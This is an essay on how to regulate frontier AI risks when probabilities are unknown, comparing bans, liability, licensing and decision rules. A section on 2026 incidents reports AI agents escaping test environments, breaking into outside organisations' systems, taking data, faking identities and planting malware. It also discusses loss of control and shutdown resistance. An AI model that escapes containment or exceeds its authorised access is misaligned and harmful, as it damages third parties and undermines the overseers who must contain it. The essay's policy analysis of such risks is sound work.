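Officials must still weigh which data are relevant to which purpose and what treatment is proportionate. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission objects to life insurers using people's spending to decide whether to cover them, but allows certain credit scores. A credit score is a probability of default. The regulator doesn't need to calculate it, but must decide whether the lender used appropriate data.

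The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is much closer to a risk assessment. An authority must show that a system exploited somebody's age, disability or social or economic situation, distorted the person's behaviour, and caused significant harm or was "reasonably likely" to cause it. The Commission gives the example of a toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. The authority does not have to prove that the company meant to endanger children, or wait until a child falls. But it must still judge probability and severity, the two parts of the Act's definition of risk, though without numbers. The Commission interprets "reasonably likely" as a plausible causal link to the harm, and looks at whether the company could have foreseen that harm. To decide whether harm is "significant", it considers how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are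 and whether the harm is reversible.

The biometric bans vary most in the exceptions they allow. Nobody may use AI to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. This ban has no exceptions, and to enforce it an authority only has to establish what the system does. Police are also generally banned from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate people suspected of serious crimes. A country must pass a law allowing these uses before its police can rely on the exceptions.

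Under these exceptions, the police must weigh the "seriousness, probability and scale" of the harm that would occur without the system against the consequences for everyone's rights if it is used. Suppose they want to scan 200,000 people at a railway station for a kidnapped child who they think has a 5% chance of passing through. If the system wrongly flags 1 face in 10,000, it will produce about 20 false matches. A judge or independent authority must decide whether a 5% chance of finding the child justifies the scan and its false matches. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

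A newer ban shows how hard it is to forbid a particular outcome of a general-purpose system. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), since 2 December the Act has prohibited AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images of real people. A company may not sell an app designed to produce such images. Nearly any capable image generator could also produce them, so a general-purpose tool is illegal only if it does so foreseeably and reproducibly and lacks adequate safeguards.

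*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The ban therefore works partly as a technology-based standard for general tools, and officials must still decide how much reduction is sufficient.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

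The Act also has a procedure that falls between the two methods. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires certain organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs.

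The organisation must send the results to the authorities, but Article 27 does not require it to calculate a score, stay below a threshold or wait for approval. A welfare office could report that its system might wrongly refuse disabled claimants, and would not have to estimate how many. The assessment can therefore be used under deep uncertainty, but an organisation could also identify a serious problem and go ahead anyway. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether the procedure protects people adequately, and argues that its scope should not be limited to the 23 rights the Act identifies.

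### Enforcement and postponement

Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover. National authorities are mainly responsible for monitoring compliance (Pingen, 2025). They and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the bans on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans took effect (Sorainen, 2026). Researchers worry that leaving so much to national authorities could make enforcement uneven (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Amendments in July 2026 partly addressed this concern by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

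The same amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that duties for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The fundamental rights assessment covers the same systems, so it moved too. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will now apply from August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

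The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Lawmakers also wanted to help European companies compete. The bans could start earlier partly because they need fewer technical standards. A company must know how to measure and test a risk before it can show that the risk is acceptable, but it can stop collecting images of people's faces without that information.

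### If risks violate rights, may anyone drive?

A ban on collecting faces avoids probability because the forbidden act is itself the wrong. It is much harder to base a rule against risky acts on rights, because most risky acts harm nobody. Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, and one version runs as follows:

1. Killing an innocent person without consent violates that person's rights.
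2. Nobody may violate this right, however much others would benefit.
3. Exposing a person to any risk of death without consent also violates it.
4. Every car journey exposes some pedestrians to a risk of death without their consent.
5. Therefore nobody may drive.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the fourth premise is hard to deny. American drivers kill about 7,300 pedestrians in roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so an average ten-mile journey has about a 1 in 45 million chance of killing one. Most people would therefore reject the third premise and say that only risks above some threshold violate rights. But under deep uncertainty, a court doesn't have the probability it needs to decide whether an act's risk exceeds that threshold.

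A threshold for each person also gives strange results when many people are at risk. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in a million risk of death. A company that exposes 300 million people to a risk of 1 in 2 million each violates nobody's rights, although it can expect to kill 150 people. A neighbour who exposes one person to a risk of 1 in 100,000 violates that person's rights.

Robert Nozick, who wanted rights to set firm limits on what people may do to one another, considered such thresholds in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and could not find a principled place to put one. His answer relies on compensation. A community may prohibit an activity that is too dangerous, such as driving by a person with severe epilepsy, but must compensate that person for the resulting disadvantage. It may permit other risky activities if the people who do them pay for the harm. Compensation reduces the loser's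 burden, but somebody still has to decide which activities are too dangerous to permit.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), doubted that people have a right against risk in addition to their right against harm. On this view, someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger acts terribly, but doesn't violate the stranger's right against harm if the gun doesn't fire. It also means that driving doesn't violate other people's rights merely by putting them at risk. But a right that is violated only when harm occurs gives a regulator little basis for acting beforehand. Such a right fits liability better than licensing, and has the same weakness as liability when nobody could pay for the harm.

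In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but allows exceptions. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social practice that benefits that person. This rules out a factory that poisons its neighbours to enrich distant shareholders, but it can allow driving, because pedestrians also use ambulances and deliveries, and most may drive if they wish.

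Hansson's answer seems the most useful for lawmakers because they can investigate who bears the danger, who receives the benefits and whether those at risk had any say, without knowing the probability of an accident. They would still need a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is to decide whether frontier AI works to people's advantage, because nobody benefits from a practice that kills everyone.

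### The Delaney Clause

The United States has used a flat ban against an uncertain harm for almost seventy years. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958 and extended to colourings in 1960, prohibits any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA must establish through an appropriate test that the substance can cause cancer, but it does not have to estimate how much of it people eat or how many would become ill.

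In the 1980s, the FDA tried to make an exception for tiny risks. It calculated that a cosmetic dye called Orange No. 17 posed a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. Even if all 240 million people then living in America had faced that risk, the expected total would have been about 0.01 cancers. A federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that the clause did not allow such an exception.

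FDA used the clause again in January 2025, when it revoked permission to use Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines. The dye had caused cancer in male rats at high doses, through a hormonal mechanism that FDA said does not occur in humans. The agency added that the available science did not support claims that these uses put people at risk. Food companies have until January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug companies have until January 2028.

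FDA was slow to apply a rule that left it no choice. It banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because of the same cancers in rats, but allowed the dye in food for another 35 years. It acted after health and consumer groups petitioned it in 2022.

Red No. 3 probably posed no danger to human health, but banning it sacrificed fairly little because the dye only coloured food and manufacturers had substitutes. Many people with diabetes valued the sweetener saccharin, however, and Congress stopped FDA's attempt to ban it in 1977. In 1996 Congress also removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, after scientists had complained that it kept out new pesticides with slight cancer risks while more dangerous old ones stayed in use. This history supports Gardiner's condition for strong precaution, that people care comparatively little about the gains they would forgo.

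FDA also brought back risk estimates by reading the clause more narrowly. Since 1982 it has held that the clause does not apply to an additive that does not cause cancer itself but contains traces of a chemical that does. FDA then estimates the risk from the traces. Without this policy, more additives would gradually have become illegal as better instruments allowed chemists to find traces that nobody could detect in 1958.

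### A duty to act on climate change

Courts can also derive duties from rights without estimating the risk to each person. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are especially dangerous to older people, but nobody could say how much Swiss policy had changed any one member's chance of dying. The European Court of Human Rights still ruled for the association by sixteen votes to one.

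The Court started from the right to respect for private and family life, which it had long held to cover serious environmental harm. It accepted the scientific evidence that climate change threatens life and health and that governments can reduce the danger. It concluded that each government must adopt rules capable of doing so, including a limit on future emissions, interim targets and regular updates. Switzerland had missed its target for 2020 and had not set an adequate limit on its remaining emissions. It was enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the danger, so the association did not have to prove that stricter rules would have prevented a specific harm.

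The ruling relies on a judgement about the government's plan instead of a probability for each person. But the government still needs estimates to calculate its emissions limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, but only 400 billion for a 67% chance. To derive a national limit from these figures, a government must choose a probability of success and decide its fair share.

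A similar case about AI catastrophe would be harder to bring. The Court relied on a strong scientific consensus and on targets that governments had already accepted. Experts disagree far more about AI catastrophe, and governments have no agreed limit that a court could hold them to. Lawyers could more plausibly apply the Court's reasoning to AI harms with better evidence, such as large-scale cybercrime.

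### Do rights need identifiable victims?

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks already favours certain answers. Risk regulators usually try to fix a technology's faults on the assumption that society will adopt it, so they may never ask whether anyone should use it at all. Risk regulation also handles countable harms better than harms such as the loss of dignity or privacy, and it often gives injured people no right to compensation. Fry adds that a supposedly neutral calculation can reproduce existing views about whose interests matter most.

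The common reply is that a right needs a holder who can complain. A claimant wrongly scored by a welfare agency can challenge the decision, but if a frontier model slightly raises everyone's chance of dying in a pandemic, nobody can show beforehand that they will be a victim. *KlimaSeniorinnen* gives this reply some support. The Court allowed only the association to proceed and rejected the complaints of four individual women, because they had not shown sufficiently intense exposure to climate change or a pressing need for individual protection.

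But the association's success also shows that an organisation can get around the problem by representing people whom nobody can yet identify. Public authorities can do the same, since they can enforce the ban on collecting facial images without finding anyone in the database who objects. The reply is therefore strongest against rights that depend on individual lawsuits. Kaminski's criticism is most persuasive where the conduct itself wrongs people, as in social scoring, and gives less guidance about a pandemic, where the main objection is that the conduct might kill people.

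### Red lines for AI

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits that AI must never cross. The organisers left the final list to governments but offered examples, which include both acts that an inspector could observe and outcomes that somebody would have to predict.

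| Proposed red line | What an inspector could check | Act or outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Whether a person must authorise each launch | Act |
| Letting AI pose as a human | What a service tells its users | Act |
| Letting AI copy or improve itself without permission | Records of what the system did, and tests of what it can do | Act if the line covers copying, outcome if it covers the ability to copy |
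| Releasing AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction | Test results and safeguards | Outcome |
| Building AI that people could not shut down after losing control | Shutdown drills | Outcome |

Even a clearly defined act may be hard to verify. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Although neither country lets the other inspect its command systems, both know what compliance means.

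The line on weapons is less clear. A chatbot that explains basic chemistry gives a weapon-maker some help, so the rule must specify how much help is too much. The chatbot's answers also vary, and its developer cannot currently guarantee that none will be dangerous. A model that fails once in a million requests and receives a billion a day fails 1,000 times a day. A regulator that cannot demand zero failures has to choose a tolerable rate, as the EU did indirectly when it required safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of sexual images.

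The last red line has a similar problem. A drill can show that staff shut down a model on a particular day, but the line concerns whether they could still do so if the model resisted or had copied itself elsewhere. An inspector who passes the model is predicting that the shutdown would also work in those conditions.

Lawmakers can instead ban an act that is easier to check than such an outcome. For example, they could forbid training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power, or forbid publishing the weights of models that pass a particular biology test. Like the Delaney Clause, these rules would stop some harmless products, and the lost benefits could be far greater than those of a food dye. The rules would also miss a dangerous model that fell below the threshold.

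Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would still define the red line by outcome, but would make developers prove that their systems will not cross it. This combines a ban with a reversed burden of proof, so officials would still have to decide what counts as proof. If they required near certainty, no developer could meet the standard for today's frontier models, and the ban would keep all of them off the market. Russell accepts that possibility, arguing that developers who do not understand their own systems must still show that those systems are safe.

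## How the approaches compare on three kinds of frontier AI harm

The six approaches replace a missing probability with different kinds of knowledge, and an estimate returns at a different point in each.

| Approach | What officials must know | When it applies | Who bears the cost of error | Where an estimate returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the developer | What counts as adequate proof | Before sale or use | People who lose a safe product | Safety factors, and the meaning of "safe enough" |
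| Staged licensing | Whether small trials would reveal the harm | Before each wider release | People in the trials, and people who wait | The size and length of the trials |
| Technology-based standard | What the best firms already achieve | Once good controls exist | People whom the best controls fail to protect | The later review of remaining risk |
| Strict liability | Who caused the harm and what it cost | After the harm | The developer until its money runs out, then victims or taxpayers | Insurance premiums, caps and punitive damages |
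| Reversibility requirement | Whether someone can stop the step in time | Before the step, and again if it goes wrong | People harmed before the stop | The decision whether a recall system is worth its cost |
| Ban on an act | What the act is and why it is wrong | Before the act | People who would have benefited from harmless cases | Exceptions, and bans that describe an outcome |

The best approach depends on the harm. For example, requiring proof of safety before sale suits a chemical that a laboratory can test, but does little about damage that appears only after millions of people have used a product for years.

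### Five questions about three harms

This section compares the approaches on three kinds of serious harm that frontier AI might cause. First, criminals might use a model that anyone can buy or download to shut down hospitals or, at worst, to make a biological weapon. Second, a company might use a new model in its own research and lose control of it. Third, schools, courts and newspapers might come to rely on AI over ten years, until few people could still check its work. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) lists this kind of growing dependence among AI's systemic risks, along with disruption of work and concentration of power.

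| Question | Attack aided by a released model | Loss of control inside a company | Slow damage across society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are small trials informative? | About what the model can do, but not about who will misuse it | About clumsy failures, but not about ones the model hides | Hardly, because the harm needs many users and many years |
| Can anyone trace the harm? | Often on the developer's servers, rarely with open weights | Usually, if the company keeps good logs | No, because it has many causes |
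| Can the responsible party pay? | For most cyberattacks, but not for a pandemic | For a break-in, but not for a catastrophe | No single party is responsible |
| Can someone stop it? | Yes on the developer's servers, no with open weights | Yes, unless the model has copied itself elsewhere | In principle, but at a cost that rises as people come to depend on AI |
| Can an inspector check compliance? | Yes, by testing the model and its safeguards | Only with access to the company | Only for specific practices |

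For a released model, most of the answers depend on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or publishes the weights. Staged access and liability for ordinary cybercrime are both workable if the model stays on the developer's servers. With open weights, any protection has to come before publication, so the strongest option is to make the developer prove that the weights are safe to publish. Wrongly blocking publication would do fairly little harm, because the developer could still sell access to the model.

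Loss of control inside a company is easier to trace and stop, at least while it is minor. But Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, identify their cause or recover from them. Liability and reversibility would both fail in those cases, which leaves rules that apply before a company's staff start using the model. Uuk and colleagues also warn regulators against demanding equally mature evidence for every danger. Loss of control has more complicated causes than, say, fraud, so the evidence for it may look weaker even if the danger is as great. They accept that this does not justify taking resources away from better-documented risks.

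None of the six approaches handles slow damage well. A trial with a thousand pupils could show whether an AI tutor weakens their arithmetic, but not what happens once examiners and employers have adapted to a generation that grew up with one. Lawsuits are difficult because there is no obvious defendant. A ban can protect people from particular acts, such as an AI system posing as a human, but gradual dependence consists mostly of choices that are each reasonable.

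Xavier suggests "if-then" triggers, restrictions that take effect automatically when a chosen warning sign appears. For example, a welfare office could have its staff decide a sample of cases without AI every six months. If they got more than 5% wrong, the office would have to return some of its work to people. Officials could measure the error rate without forecasting anything, though choosing 5% would still involve a judgment about how much lost skill is dangerous. Xavier has not tested the idea in practice.

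### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when AI agents left the test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The agents entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and took some private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

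The agents first entered an outside system on 9 July. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected a breach. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the extent of the activity. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public on 21 July. It also isolated the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs.

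Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, with the earliest case in April. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of the intrusions. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed them.

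Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. Its newest model stopped when it identified its target as real, while an older one continued. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

On 5 August, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both disclosed further escapes by AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

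### What each approach would have required

If the burden of proof had been on the companies, each would have had to show before the tests that its agents could not reach outside systems. Officials would have needed a standard for containment, such as having an independent team try every way out, but not an estimate of how likely an escape was. Anthropic's review suggests that this would have helped, since it lists checking every internet connection beforehand among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. After an escape, the company could not have resumed the tests until it proved that it had repaired the environment.

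Staged licensing would have begun with a few agents on isolated machines, and sent the model back to that stage after any escape. It fits these incidents poorly, because the tests were already an early stage, and early stages are meant to find dangers while harm is still small. A small first stage could also have missed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a random sample of 3,000 of Anthropic's runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

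A technology-based standard would have required every developer to match the best containment in the industry. That might have been too weak, since containment failed at two of the leading companies. Regulators could instead have based the standard on laboratories that study computer viruses on machines with no outside connection. After the incidents, they could have required OpenAI's rivals to adopt at least its new measures, such as more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. They could also have required developers to review their old tests, as Anthropic encouraged others to do.

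Strict liability would have required nothing of the companies beforehand, but afterwards they would have owed the organisations for their losses and the clean-up, even if nobody had been careless. But an organisation can claim only if it knows about the break-in, and at least two learned of it from Anthropic. The compensation would probably also have been small for either company. A strong incentive would have required punitive damages for near misses, which a jury could set only by estimating how often such incidents lead to catastrophe.

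Under a reversibility requirement, each company would have needed a tested way to halt its agents quickly. Both could stop their tests once they knew what was happening, but OpenAI took ten days to notice, and Anthropic took at least twelve weeks in its earliest case. The requirement would therefore have needed a time limit for detection as well as for stopping, though even a fast stop cannot take back data that an agent has already copied.

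Lawmakers could also have banned developers from letting a test agent enter a system without its owner's consent. Unlike the main US hacking law, this ban would not require proof of intent, so an inspector could establish a violation from the logs. But neither company meant its agents to break in, so the ban would have prevented the incidents only by making the companies check their containment more carefully.

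A duty to prove containment would probably have done the most good, because it concerns the test environment, which engineers can inspect even though they often cannot inspect the model's motives. It would have worked best with a duty to report escapes, since none of the six approaches automatically requires a company to tell the people affected. Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

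### The EU dispute over research testing

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to examine what could go wrong and limit the danger. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.

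According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission's AI Office found that the documents companies had handed over voluntarily were insufficient. It sent them formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing their replies.

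The companies' best defence is that the duties begin only when a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But the exemption for unreleased models does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this rule applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

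Some lawyers read the exemption more narrowly. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it ends once a model is deployed, even if only the company's own staff use it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) likewise argues that the Act may apply to models a company never releases. On this reading, the case could depend on whether OpenAI was still only testing the research model or had put it to use.

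OpenAI's defence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had begun to release. Agents running on that model copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also argue that the companies assessed the risks of their internal research badly. The gap may remain whatever happens in this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

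The exemption is sensible for tests that affect nobody outside the laboratory. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the concern that the Act already makes ordinary research harder, and removing the exemption would add to that burden. Lawmakers could instead limit the exemption to tests that stay contained, and require proof of containment only for the most capable models. This would change little for a university group with a small model.

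### Choosing without probabilities

All these rules leave open what an official should do when a developer can neither prove that a model is safe nor make its release reversible. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such choices that use no probabilities. Under the maximin rule, the official chooses the option with the best worst case. Another rule, minimax regret, uses the shortfall between an option's result and the best result achievable in the same circumstances. This shortfall is called "regret", and the official chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

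Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is harmful, while holding it back brings 0 either way. In the lower half of the table, the benefit is 200 instead of 10.

| Option | If harmless | If harmful | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, benefit of 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Release, benefit of 200 | 200 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
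| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

With a benefit of 10, both rules require holding the model back. With a benefit of 200, holding it back risks missing a gain of 200, while releasing it risks an avoidable loss of only 100, so minimax regret requires release. Maximin still requires holding it back, however large the benefit.

Cass Sunstein, who criticised the strong precautionary principle, defends a limited use of maximin in *Maximin* (2020). He thinks it is a terrible rule for most regulation because it ignores the size and likelihood of gains. But if officials cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic, they may reasonably pay to eliminate it, much as a household buys insurance. He adds that this is hard to justify if the precaution is very expensive or prevents very large gains, such as a cure for a common disease.

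The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic objection to maximin in 1975. Someone in New York with a dull job is offered a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires keeping the dull job. A defender can reply that we know flying is safe, and that maximin is meant for cases where we lack such knowledge.

But officials usually know something, even under deep uncertainty. If p is the probability that the model is harmful, b the benefit and L the loss, release has a positive expected value when

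$$p < \frac{b}{b+L}$$

With a benefit of 10, the threshold is about 9%. A group that puts p at 0.1% would release the model and a group that puts it at 25% would not, so their disagreement affects the decision. With a benefit of 200, the threshold is 67%, and both groups would release the model. Under maximin, neither group would release it in either case. But both thresholds assume a loss of 100, and few people would accept that as a fair measure of human extinction if a good product is worth 200.

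A stranger defect of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody should choose can change which option it favors. In the earlier example with a benefit of 10, the rule favors holding the model back. Now suppose the developer could also publish the weights, which would yield 150 if the model is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful. The largest regret is then 1,000 for publishing, 150 for holding back and 140 for the original release, so the rule favors the original release even though nothing about that release has changed.

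Both rules also contain an implicit estimate of the probability of harm. In this simple example, minimax regret recommends release whenever b is greater than L, as if p were 50%, and maximin decides as if harm were certain. An official who adopts either rule because no probability is defensible will therefore make the same choices as someone who holds a rather extreme estimate.

The rules are most useful when they agree. Both would favour withholding the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, if the public could get most of the model's benefits by using it on the developer's servers. They are less useful for slow damage, where the worst case of adopting AI and the worst case of rejecting it may both be very bad.

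### Preparing for surprises instead of preventing them

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent predicted dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers that nobody predicted. He thought that governments put too much effort into anticipation. He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things, so a society that demands proof of safety before every trial learns less. It also spends resources preventing many predicted dangers that would never have arrived. Wildavsky compared taking such risks to jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall.

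Suppose a country lists twenty kinds of cyberattack, all equally likely and equally damaging. It can afford either to prevent five of them or to build backups that halve the damage from any attack. Prevention removes 25% of the expected damage, and backups remove 50%. If the attack is of a kind not on the list, prevention removes nothing, but the backups still halve the damage. However, if one kind of attack would do most of the damage and also destroy the backups, it is better to prevent that one.

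The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the resilience argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that governments can restrict access to powerful models for long, since the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. A society that relied on such restrictions would be fragile, because one leak of a capable model would end its protection. They would rather strengthen the defenses of likely targets. A model often can't distinguish a request for a marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are useful whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous.

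Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson from the July breach. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he argues that no company working in secret will solve AI safety, and calls for "broad access to AI for every defender". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking skills soon. If that is right, restricting the most capable models mainly gives defenders more time.

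Howell relies more on redress than on stronger defences, and would write rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology in general. This approach suits harms that people can notice and repair. The 2026 incidents only partly support it. Hugging Face detected its intruders before OpenAI did, but two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing.

Wildavsky's argument also assumes that people survive their errors and can learn from them. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone had learned enough, and people might not get a second attempt if they could not shut down a model. With slow damage, the problem is that resilience depends on people who can manage when a system fails, and heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills they need. Resilience therefore seems a good general policy for ordinary cybercrime and accidents, but a poor substitute for prevention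 where a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

Two approaches are worth combining if one works where the other fails. To limit attacks aided by a released model, a developer could keep the model on its own servers while widening access in stages. A technology-based standard could require the best available filters, and strict liability with compulsory insurance could cover the damage from attacks that got through. Hospitals and power companies would still need backups. This combination is weakest when the weights are published, so the developer should have to prove its case before publishing them.

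Loss of control inside a company calls for a different combination of approaches. Before staff used a new model, the company would have to prove to government inspectors that it could contain the model and could detect and stop an escape. Liability could then punish careless near misses, and a duty to report, backed by heavy penalties, would give inspectors evidence that they could not get from tests.

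For slow damage, officials could combine bans on specific acts with backups and Xavier's automatic triggers. This combination is the weakest because nobody knows which warning signs to watch. Xavier notes that media reports can give early warning, although news coverage follows public interest as well as actual harm. Regular reviews could at least add warning signs as people discover them.

Adding layers of protection helps less if they fail together. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents, but it had switched them off to see what the models could do without them. That left containment as the main protection. A regulator should check which safeguards are on in each situation, not only how many a company has.

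Combinations also take money and time, and a small developer may be unable to afford proof, insurance and inspection together. That is a good reason to apply the full set only to the most capable models. Computing power is a convenient way to identify them, but Xavier warns that developers now gain much of their models' ability from methods applied after the main training run. A threshold based only on the computing power used in that run would miss some of those gains.

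### Rapid progress and foreign competitors

Fast progress weakens approaches that need new evidence about each model, but rules about a company's facilities and conduct stay useful for longer. For example, an inspector who has checked that a test environment has no outside connection doesn't have to start again for every model, although a more capable model may find flaws in the environment that earlier models missed.

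Nobody knows how fast AI will progress. Xavier describes how the OECD sets out several paths for AI up to 2030, from a plateau to faster progress, without assigning them probabilities. A government can ask whether its rules would work on each path. Staged licensing would work well if progress slowed, since the evidence would stay relevant, but could become a formality if progress accelerated. A duty to keep tested backups would be useful on every path, so the case for it does not depend on a forecast.

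Foreign competitors change the value of holding a model back. In the earlier example, holding back was worth 0 even if the model was harmful. Suppose a foreign company will release an equally capable model regardless, so that holding back is worth −100 if the technology is harmful. If releasing the domestic model as well does no further damage, release is better when the technology is harmless and no worse when it is harmful. But if a second release would raise the damage from 100 to 120, and the benefit of releasing a harmless model is still 10, holding back is again the better choice under both maximin and minimax regret.

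This weakens the competition argument, which is strongest when a rival is about to publish the weights of an equally dangerous model. If the rival is a year behind, withholding the weights prevents a year of harm and gives defenders time to repair their systems. The argument hardly applies to loss of control inside a company, because a model's escape at home is just as harmful if a foreign laboratory is careless too. Proving containment may slow a company down, but the company can still build and use the model.

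Governments also have some influence over foreign developers that want to sell in their markets. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, have had to answer the EU's questions. The EU has no such influence over a developer that publishes weights abroad and does no business in the EU. A government can still protect against that developer's models by strengthening its hospitals, networks and laboratories, or try to negotiate limits with the developer's government.
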